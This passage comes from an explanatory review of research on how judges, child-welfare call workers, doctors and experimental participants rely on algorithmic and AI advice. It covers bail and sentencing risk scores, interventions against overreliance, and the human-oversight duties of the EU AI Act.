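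She then corrected for judges who had not used the risk levels before the law. To do this, she used the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides. The gap at that line was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% lowers the effect of the recommendation to between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or an increase of 30–40%. An earlier version of the paper by Albright (2024) had put the increase at 50%. The new range is also uncertain, because the estimates from before the law cover less than three months and are imprecise.

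### Were the judges looking for cover?

Albright inferred the judges' motive from their decisions and did not measure whether they worried about blame. Her test also assumes that the recommendation gave them no new information, which may be wrong. Judges were told that a defendant's risk was "moderate", but not how many moderate-risk defendants miss court or commit another crime. They may have inferred from a recommendation to release such people without money bail that the number was fairly low. They may also have accepted that the legislature was entitled to decide how often the state should demand bail.

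The defendants with no risk factors help to answer the first objection, since judges had little to learn about them. They don't help with the second. Albright's other evidence for cover is anecdotal. Judges in New York City, for example, reportedly often said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail committed a deadly crime, and critics pointed out that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment.

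If the judges did want protection from blame, deferring may have improved their decisions. In the earlier example, a wrong release was four times as bad as jailing someone unnecessarily, so judges should release anyone whose risk is below 20%. A judge who fears bad press might treat a wrong release as nine times as bad, and release only people whose risk is below 10%. If a recommendation to release shields her from enough blame that she goes back to treating it as four times as bad, her threshold returns to 20%. The recommendation then corrects a distortion in her judgment, whereas in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, fear of contradicting a recommendation distorted the judgment of someone who had weighed the errors correctly.

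The public gained less from the law than the bail figures suggest. The American Constitution Society (2018) concluded in a brief that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. This doesn't contradict Albright's result, because a defendant who can pay money bail is released anyway.

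Evidence from other places is suggestive but harder to interpret. In US immigration detention, release rates fell by half after officials stopped getting recommendations to release people, according to a study by Hausman that Albright cites. The risk predictions changed at the same time, so either change could have caused the drop.

### Judges before an election

Judges should have more reason to follow advice that protects them from blame when voters are paying attention. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*. Just before an election, judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly after the election.

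This is the closest court parallel to Harvey and Fischer's experiment. In both, the task stays the same, errors have worse consequences for the person deciding, and people defer more. The number of defendants who missed court or committed crimes changed little, so better use of the algorithm does not seem to explain why the judges deferred more.

However, a judge who wanted to look tough on crime would also have detained more high-risk defendants, even without an algorithm. To show that judges wanted protection from blame, researchers would also need to find that they followed release recommendations more often before an election. If judges followed them less often, fear of seeming lenient would be the better explanation.

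More deference to an algorithm isn't necessarily bad for bail decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a 2023 working paper by the same three economists, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10%, who did better than the algorithm, were more likely to use relevant information it lacked and less likely to overreact to dramatic events.

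Albright mentions one such overreaction from this research, in which judges became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. The arrest gives a judge no information about the person in front of her. It might remind her how voters react to a mistaken release, or make violent crime seem more common.

### Risk scores in Virginia

Judges in Virginia had more freedom to disagree with an algorithm, and they exercised that freedom. In the early 2000s, the state added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies and sex offenses. The guidelines recommended sentences without jail or prison for nonviolent offenders with low scores, and allowed longer sentences for sex offenders with high scores.

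*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compares defendants whose risk scores fell just on either side of a cutoff. Nonviolent offenders who barely qualified for a recommendation of leniency were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who barely missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Sex offenders just over the cutoff for longer sentences got 34% more time than those just below it. The two groups at each cutoff have almost the same risk, so the recommendation must have influenced the judges. The comparison can't show why, because a judge may treat a recommendation as a sign of low risk or as an excuse for leniency.

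Judges, though, gave an alternative to prison to fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders for whom the algorithm recommended one. They also appeared to use the scores less over time. Sentences became shorter for people with low scores and longer for people with high scores, but total incarceration for nonviolent offences did not change. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that fewer people reoffended, and the published version of their study (2024) also reports no detectable gain in public safety.

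Judges overrode many of the algorithm's recommendations because the defendants were young, a reason unrelated to accuracy or blame. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so the algorithm gave them high scores, but judges have long considered young offenders less culpable. The table shows how defendants under 23 fared relative to older ones, both in practice and in a simulation in which judges followed every recommendation.

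| Change for young defendants relative to older ones | What happened | If judges had always complied |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of incarceration | Up 4 percentage points | Up 15 percentage points |
| Length of sentence | Up 12% | Up 53% |

If a judge is lenient towards a high-risk 19-year-old who then reoffends, the judge has underrelied on the score by the definition used for yes/no decisions. But the algorithm predicts only reoffending, and the judge must also decide what the young man deserves, so even a good prediction may rightly carry little weight. Judges were also more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores, which partly explains why racial disparities grew in the courts where the scores seemed to matter most.

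The best evidence for responsibility sharing in Virginia comes from the sentencing of sex offenders. The state designed the tool only to lengthen their sentences, but on average their sentences became shorter. Judges gave high-risk offenders longer sentences, but they shortened the sentences of low-risk offenders by more, even though the guidelines did not call for any reduction.

Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges politically by giving them a second opinion to point to. Many judges told them in interviews that a judge faces worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have. Stevenson and Doleac call this explanation the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after an offender featured in political attack advertisements in the 1980s.

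The change could also have happened because judges concluded from the scores that sex offenders were less dangerous than they had thought. Stevenson and Doleac find this explanation less satisfying because the tool only ranked offenders and didn't give their reoffending rates. But a ranking can still reassure a judge that one offender is less risky than most. The data also included relatively few sex offenders. And judges seemed to lose interest in the scores for nonviolent offenders, which is odd if a low score offered valuable protection in general.

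### A faulty score at a child abuse hotline

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created something close to an experiment with wrong advice. Call workers at the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on records of earlier welfare cases, criminal history and other public services. When the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was high enough, the screen showed a "mandatory" label, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

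For some time the system miscalculated part of its data, often by entering a zero where the records showed something had happened. Most scores were right or nearly right, but some were badly wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues later worked out what each score should have been and compared it with the score the worker had seen. Their post-launch data run to December 2017 and cover 11,802 reports in which workers had a real choice.

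| What the worker saw | What the score should have been | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| "Mandatory" label | All cases with the label | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label | Too low for the label | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | The same or lower | About 30% |

Workers followed wrong labels less often than right ones, even though rejecting a label meant asking a supervisor. They did even better when the system had underestimated the risk. Among families who should have had the label, workers investigated about the same proportion whatever score they saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low. Social workers who then visited the families mostly agreed with these decisions. Among families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

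The workers did take some account of the tool. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the reports that would have received the label, and afterwards they investigated 71%. They still investigated about 45% of all reports, probably because the county had no capacity for more, so the score mainly changed which families they investigated.

Workers could resist wrong scores because they had other information. They had heard the call themselves, and they could open the records the score was supposed to be based on, so they could see an earlier case that the system had counted as zero. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well.

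Nobody knows how many of the wrongly labelled families the workers would have investigated without the label. The 57% figure is higher than the 45% for all reports, but families close to the threshold probably looked riskier than average anyway. The label may still have led to some unnecessary investigations, which can be very distressing for a family. Below the highest scores, workers also showed little sign of correcting scores that were too high.

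De-Arteaga and colleagues did not study blame, but their results count against one form of responsibility sharing, in which workers use a low score as an excuse to close a file. Workers investigated around 30% of the families with the lowest displayed scores. A low score may be a poor excuse when a child dies and the worker heard the call. Fear of missing an abused child could also explain why workers corrected scores that were too low more reliably than scores that were too high. A simpler explanation is that the fault involved missing records, which are easy to spot for anyone who opens the file.

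### Doctors who phone a microbiologist

Hospital doctors often share decisions with human advisers, and they talk openly about who carries the responsibility. For *Mapping the decision pathways of acute infection management in secondary care*, Rawson, Charani and colleagues (2016) interviewed 20 doctors at a London hospital trust between August 2015 and April 2016. Nine were consultants, the senior doctors responsible for patients, and the other 11 were in training. All treated infections, but none specialised in them. They relied on the hospital's antibiotic guidelines and could phone a microbiologist about difficult cases.

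The guidelines gave junior doctors protection as well as information. Rawson and colleagues conclude that following them shielded juniors from the judgment of senior colleagues, even when the decision turned out to be wrong. One junior described having "a nice cushion" from above if they prescribed an antibiotic that did not work against the patient's infection. If juniors departed from the guidelines, a pharmacist would ask why.

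This protection was lopsided. Juniors feared missing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and their seniors expected them to start antibiotics quickly. Hardly anyone expected them to stop a treatment, so they left that to consultants. One registrar, a doctor in specialist training, recalled that antibiotics had been the easy option in earlier years "because you didn't want to get in trouble". An unnecessary antibiotic may help the patient or at least do them no harm. But bacteria that become resistant may endanger other patients years later, and nobody is likely to trace that harm to one junior doctor.

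Consultants were much less willing to defer. They complained that microbiologists bore little responsibility for the outcome of the treatment they recommended. The consultant would still have to look after the patient if it failed. Rawson and colleagues report that this made consultants especially reluctant to change a decision on a junior microbiologist's advice.

An adviser who faces no consequences for being wrong is little help to someone who wants to share responsibility. He may also give worse advice, because he has less reason to be careful. The interviews support this second concern more strongly. Doctors pointed out that microbiologists had not seen the patient, that a different one answered each time, and that some seemed to want to deal with the question quickly. A consultant could discount their advice for these reasons even if she wasn't thinking about blame.

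In one case, though, a doctor described responsibility passing to a senior colleague. A cardiology registrar said that a microbiologist's advice to stop an antibiotic was awkward to act on, because the decision would be the registrar's own. Once a consultant microbiologist had come and approved it, "that becomes their decision". The medical advice was the same in both situations, but the consultant's approval apparently relieved the registrar of responsibility in a way that advice by phone did not. Similarly, people in the delegation experiments preferred to hand choices to someone who could take responsibility for them.

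Twenty volunteers from one hospital trust can't show how common these attitudes are, and people don't always know why they follow advice. The interviews took place before doctors had today's AI systems, and they concerned human advisers and written guidelines. An AI system bears no consequences, so a consultant could make the same complaint about it. But a junior doctor could use it much as they use a guideline, if senior colleagues accepted its advice as a justification.

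Professionals can also start ignoring advice, as doctors' experience with computer warnings shows. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) cites 2021 research by Wong and colleagues in which even a few bad sepsis predictions could cause "alert fatigue", where clinicians respond less to later warnings. A doctor who fears blame may follow the first doubtful warning, but she can't investigate every false alarm on a busy ward.

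### Which laboratory results hold up at work?

Evidence from the hotline supports the idea that people resist wrong advice when they can check it. Call workers could open a family's records, much as participants in the reasoning experiments could work through the problem again, and both groups caught many mistakes. Judges who override a bail algorithm are predicting what a stranger will do, and they can't look up the answer. Most of them did worse than the algorithm despite their years of experience. Access to useful information seems to have protected people from bad advice more than professional status did.

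Professionals also see far more cases than people in an experiment, so they could learn how good an adviser is, but their feedback is often one-sided. Judges never see what jailed defendants would have done if free, so they can work for years without discovering that they override good advice too often. The juniors in London similarly complained that senior doctors changed their prescriptions without explaining why.

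In one trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a single judge saw risk scores only in even-numbered cases. Raji and Liu argue that a judge who sees scores in half of cases may ignore them to treat everyone alike, and might follow them more if they came with every case. Their evidence comes from mathematical models and a simulation, so the size of this effect in real courts is unknown. If they are right, a trial like this could underestimate how much people would defer to an algorithm once a court adopted it fully.

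Like many people in laboratory studies, professionals follow some advice and reject the rest. They sometimes accept mistakes in one direction more readily than in the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research on sentencing in Maryland, where officials had made arithmetical errors in the recommended sentences. For violent offences, judges were more likely to follow recommendations that were mistakenly too low than ones that were mistakenly too high. This fits the idea that judges need an excuse to be lenient but not to be severe. Another possible explanation is that the judges thought the guidelines too harsh and would have gone below them anyway.

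None of these studies repeats the comparison behind Harvey and Fischer's doubling, because none varied how serious an error would be for the person affected while keeping the advice the same. The Kentucky law and the elections changed the judges' own position, and judges followed recommendations more in both cases. They plausibly did so to protect themselves, since a mistaken release can end a career. Hotline workers also faced terrible consequences if they missed an abused child, but what they could see in the records explains more of their behaviour.

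## What brings reliance closer to the quality of the advice?

Call workers in Allegheny County rejected many wrong risk scores because they could check them against the family's records. Most people who receive advice can't check it that easily, so researchers have looked for other ways to help them tell good advice from bad.

An intervention that makes people follow wrong advice less often may also make them reject correct advice more often. A useful one reduces overreliance or underreliance without increasing the other, and ideally reduces both. Many experiments count only one of these errors, but changes in overall accuracy often give a clue to the other.

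### Telling people how accurate the adviser is

The simplest approach is to tell people how often the adviser is right. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 545 Americans, using transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s television show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. Participants read five transcripts and guessed who the real person was in each. They then saw an AI system's guesses and could switch to them. They earned $3 if their final answer was right on one randomly chosen transcript.

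The AI's guesses came from GPT-4. The researchers selected transcripts so that it was right on one, two or three of the five. They told roughly half of the participants how many it had got right.

| How often the AI was right | Switched to its answer, not told | Switched to its answer, told | Change from own accuracy, not told | Change from own accuracy, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | About 0 |
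| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | About +10 points | About +10 points |

Participants who did not know the AI's record relied on all three advisers about equally, and the worst one made them less accurate than they had been alone. Participants typically expected the AI to be right 60% of the time. Those who learned that it was right much less often switched their answers less and avoided the loss in accuracy.

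The benefit of knowing the adviser's record may be smaller than it looks. With the worst adviser, final accuracy was almost the same whether people knew its record (25%) or not (26%). The group that did not know the record had higher unaided accuracy, about 31% against 25%, so it had more right answers to give up. That difference was probably due to chance, since nobody had yet heard about the AI.

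Disclosure also did not reduce underreliance. Anyone who always followed the best adviser would have been right 60% of the time, but participants were right only 46% to 48% of the time, even when they knew its record. Overconfidence probably explains this. On average, participants were about 60% confident in their own guesses, but only about 37% of those guesses were right. Someone who thinks she is right 60% of the time has little reason to follow an adviser with the same record. She needs to know her own accuracy as well as the adviser's, and Bhattacharya and colleagues did not test what happens when people know both.

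Participants also learned the AI's accuracy on the same transcripts they were given. In real life, an accuracy figure comes from other cases, and a chatbot may be excellent at one subject and poor at another. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites research suggesting that people struggle to predict how a language model will do in one area from its successes and failures in another. A single accuracy figure could therefore mislead a user about how reliable the chatbot is on her question.

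### Feedback and confidence figures

Feedback on each case lets people learn how good the adviser is and how good they are themselves. It has the best record of reducing both errors, since it helped people tell good advice from bad in Yaniv and Kleinberger's experiment and, combined with rewards, in Shaw and Nave's.

Feedback is hard to provide in the settings where errors do the most harm. A general practitioner, for example, may wait months to learn whether a patient had cancer. A hospital could instead give its radiologists a set of old scans with known outcomes, then show them how often they and the AI system were each right. This training would work only if the old scans resembled new ones.

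An AI system can also show its confidence in each answer to help people decide which answers to question. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) describes an experiment on healthy eating in which some participants saw a message such as "The AI is 60% confident in its suggestion" whenever the system was unsure. They did no better than participants who saw the same suggestion and explanation without the message.

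People may not know what to do with a probability. A researcher who studied how people use classification algorithms told Krass, a writer for an MIT research group, that users consistently fail to combine an algorithm's output with their own information as the rules of probability require. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, propose replacing detailed scores with a few categories and choosing the boundaries to offset the mistakes people usually make. For example, if doctors overreact to small differences between mid-range scores, a system could put all those scores in one category. The best boundaries depend on which mistakes people make, so a hospital would have to study its own doctors first.

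### Making people think first

Many people follow wrong advice because they accept it before they have thought about the question. Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of getting people to think first. Participants saw pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. The AI named the right ingredient for 75% of the meals. In one version, participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds to see the AI's suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

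The table compares these versions with ones that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately. It is based on 199 people and covers only the choice of which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

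Thinking first reduced overreliance considerably, but on meals where the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than people without AI. Accuracy rose 19 points on these meals, which were a quarter of the total, but only 1 point overall. This implies that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on the meals where the AI was right. Buçinca and colleagues did not measure underreliance directly, but these numbers suggest that thinking first partly replaced overreliance with underreliance.

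The three versions did not differ reliably, so there is no evidence that recording one's own answer works better than a 30-second wait. Recording an answer may even encourage underreliance, because people tend to stay too close to an answer they have already given.

Recording a first answer also shows a hospital how accurate its doctors are without the system. It may protect a doctor who disagrees with the system, since mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's result. It may also preserve information that the AI lacks. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, describes an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions and the patient's clinical history. Without AI, the history helped them most in the cases where it was most informative. When they saw an AI prediction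 alongside the history, this relationship reversed. Radiologists might avoid this by recording a reading based on the X-ray and the history before they see the prediction, but this would need to be tested.

With generative AI, people often have to judge a long document instead of a single suggestion. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people five writing tasks. An AI system produced a plan and a draft for each task, and three of the five contained planted errors. Before giving their verdict, one group had to identify hidden assumptions in the plan, a second had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third had to do both, and a fourth did neither.

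People prompted to look for assumptions had the lowest rates of both overreliance and underreliance, but neither rate differed reliably from that of the group with no prompt. The only clear difference in overreliance was between the two prompts: people asked about changing a step overrelied more than people asked to look for assumptions. Participants rated the combination of both prompts as the most helpful, although it had no clear effect on their accuracy.

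But in a further analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, people who looked for assumptions had less than half the odds of giving an accurate verdict, compared with people who had no prompt. The analysis ranks the four groups in exactly the opposite order to the raw figures. It also makes the tasks with planted errors look easier than the others, although the raw figures show that they were harder. This may be because the analysis counted wrong verdicts as right ones. If so, the prompt helped substantially. Until Ghosh and colleagues explain the discrepancy, their experiment can't show whether looking for assumptions works.

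### Advice that is easy to check

Thinking longer helps little if a person can't tell which answer is right. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people choose, perhaps without noticing, between checking advice and accepting it, and that they check when it is worth the effort. Checking is more worthwhile when the stakes are higher or when a good explanation makes it easier.

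They tested the second idea with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, and an AI system suggested one. The suggestion was right 80% of the time, about as often as people in a pilot study who worked alone. For half of the 340 participants, the screen also showed the AI's route as a coloured line. When the suggestion was wrong, the line went through a wall, so people could catch the mistake by following the line instead of solving the maze.

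The line reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares. In small mazes, people could find the exit almost as easily without it. Another 170 people saw the route as written directions ("left, up, right"), and they followed wrong suggestions about as often as people who saw no explanation. Written directions are much harder to compare with a maze than a line is.

In a small follow-up, the line turned blue after it passed through a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. Vasconcelos et al. did not measure underreliance. But in the largest mazes the ordinary line also made people more accurate overall, so it probably did more than make them suspicious of an AI that was usually right.

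These explanations were unusual in that they always exposed the mistake. A language model can explain a wrong answer fluently, and a reader may take the fluency as a sign that the answer is right. To be useful, the explanation has to give her something she can compare with the facts.

Medical software can make its advice somewhat easier to check. A systematic review cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that the effort of checking helps explain why doctors follow incorrect advice from such software. A cancer calculator could list the symptoms and test results behind its estimate, so that a general practitioner would notice if it had left out her patient's weight loss. But she could check only those inputs, and nothing on the screen could show her whether an estimate of, say, 30% is right for a patient with those symptoms.

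### Flagging a problem without recommending an answer

An AI system can also point out that a decision matters and leave the person to make it. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested this with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. The players played some games without help, some in which a chess program showed them the best move at certain critical moments, and some in which it only indicated that the moment was critical.

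Both kinds of help improved results. Players found more of the best moves when the program showed them, but they played worse on the moves that followed, making more mistakes and taking longer to decide. When the program only flagged a critical moment, the immediate improvement was smaller, but players also did better on later moves. Expert players got over 70% of the benefit of a recommended move from a flag alone, while novices got less.

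Poulidis and colleagues think that players who were given a move stopped thinking about the game, so they were unprepared when the help ended. Another possible explanation is that the recommended moves left players in positions that were too difficult for them. A chess program picks the move that is best if the player goes on to play perfectly, but that move may lead to a complicated position that a strong program could win and an ordinary player can't handle. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, propose recommending the move with the best expected result given how people actually play, and they tested this in simulated games. Moves chosen this way would help if difficult positions caused the later mistakes, but might not if players had stopped thinking.

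Chess is also a poor test of overreliance, because the program's advice is almost always right. The experiment shows that following good advice can have a downside later, but it doesn't show that flags protect people from bad advice. A flag can't recommend a wrong answer, but it can draw attention to the wrong place or be missing when it is needed. People make what automation researchers call an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, and an error of omission when they miss a problem that the system didn't point out. Flags might reduce errors of commission without reducing errors of omission, which students in Skitka's flying task made when their aid failed to alert them.

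Poulidis and colleagues conclude that flags suit experts with time to think and recommendations suit urgent decisions. For example, a pilot about to collide with another aircraft needs to be told which way to turn.

### Changing who answers for mistakes

The measures described so far are meant for people who follow bad advice because they can't recognise it or don't try to. If people follow advice to avoid blame, they may follow it even when they know it is probably wrong, and showing them an accuracy figure won't help. Most remedies for this have only been proposed.

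One option is to ask people for reasons when they agree with advice as well as when they disagree. Many organisations ask only about disagreement, as Kentucky did with its judges and Allegheny County with its hotline workers. This makes agreeing easier than disagreeing, whatever the quality of the advice. Asking for a reason every time would remove that difference, but it takes time, and people may write the same empty phrase in every case. Researchers could test it by counting both kinds of error among staff who give reasons for every decision, only for disagreements, or never.

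Organisations could also judge how people reached a decision instead of how it turned out. A supervisor might review a sample of cases in which staff followed the advice and a sample in which they did not, without knowing the outcomes. The supervisor would then not blame a doctor who had good grounds for overriding the system, even if the patient did badly, but would fault one who accepted its advice without looking at the scan. The jury experiment with the two readings suggests that people can judge others in this way, but it measured only how jurors react to radiologists, not whether radiologists would rely on AI differently as a result.

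The third proposal, to make an AI system's manufacturer bear part of the liability, would give the manufacturer a reason to improve the advice and to be honest about its accuracy, but it could also lead doctors to follow the advice too often. If the manufacturer pays half of the damages when a doctor follows wrong advice and nothing when she overrides right advice, she would do best to follow the system whenever it is right in more than a third of their disagreements. This follows from the earlier calculation of shared blame, ignoring any fixed reluctance to give up her own view. If her hospital also paid half of the damages when she had overridden the system after a proper examination, the figure would return to one half, the standard for calibrated reliance, because she would pay the same share either way, which matters more for her decision than who pays the rest.

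### What EU law requires

The European Union has made human oversight a legal duty. Article 14 of its AI Act, in the text adopted in 2024, applies to high-risk systems, such as those that help authorities decide who receives welfare benefits or help courts interpret facts and law. Companies that develop these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

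- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

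The evidence supports some of this. Overseers who know a system's limits and have the authority to override it are better placed to reject wrong advice. But awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy by itself. Mei and colleagues warned participants that ChatGPT could make mistakes, but people who looked at one of its wrong answers still usually accepted it. Article 14 also mentions overreliance but not underreliance. An official who overrides a good system too often would also harm people, and a warning about automation bias might encourage her to do so.

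The Act doesn't say how many of a system's mistakes an overseer should be able to catch. Green, writing about the original 2021 proposal and similar laws elsewhere, wants a stricter rule. Before a government agency uses an algorithm for important decisions, it would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable and provide evidence that its staff can oversee it. The agency would publish this document and could start using the algorithm only after public review and approval. Agencies would therefore have to test whether oversight works, but no government has yet shown that the rule leads to better decisions.

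The duties in Article 14 don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include Article 14 and the duty to assign competent overseers, according to *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. For systems classed as high-risk because of what people use them for, including those in courts and welfare offices, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

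### When is it right to discourage reliance?

Making people more sceptical can help or harm, depending on how good the advice is. The meal experiment can be used to estimate how good the advice must be before the harm outweighs the benefit. Thinking first raised accuracy by about 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points when the AI was right. The table applies these figures to systems of different quality.

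| How often the AI is right | Change in overall accuracy from thinking first |
|---|---|
| 50% | +7 points |
| 75% (as in the experiment) | +1 point |
| 90% | About −3 points |
| 95% | About −4 points |

The prompt starts to cause more errors than it prevents when the system is right about 79% of the time. This figure is rough, because people would probably treat a system differently once they noticed that it was nearly always right, and other tasks would give different figures. Still, it shows why the same prompt could be sensible for a new chatbot and harmful for a well-tested medical device. If the system were right 95% of the time, about 38 more decisions in every 1,000 would be wrong with the prompt than without it. If those decisions were about which patients needed immediate treatment for sepsis, some patients could die because the hospital had tried to prevent overreliance.

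Discouraging reliance makes the most sense when nobody knows how accurate the advice is and the person receiving it can't check it. Participants in the film experiments were roughly in this position, and so is a welfare office that buys an untested system. Warning staff to be careful would be a poor substitute for testing the system first. Once the office knows how accurate the system and its staff each are, it can decide whether to encourage reliance, discourage it or drop the system.

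General scepticism does harm when the adviser is known to be better. Most bail judges who overrode the algorithm did worse than it would have. In a chess experiment described in *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice*, players ignored too much high-quality advice, and sticking to their first idea hurt weaker players more than strong ones. A measure that encourages people to trust themselves may therefore do the most harm to those who most need good advice.

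Even then, a person should be able to override the adviser when she has specific information that the advice doesn't take into account. A general practitioner whose patient mentions a brother with bowel cancer has a reason to raise the calculator's estimate if the calculator doesn't include family history. A vague feeling that 30% sounds too high is a much weaker reason to lower it. A hospital could tell its doctors which facts the calculator leaves out and ask them to look for those, which takes less effort than doubting every estimate.
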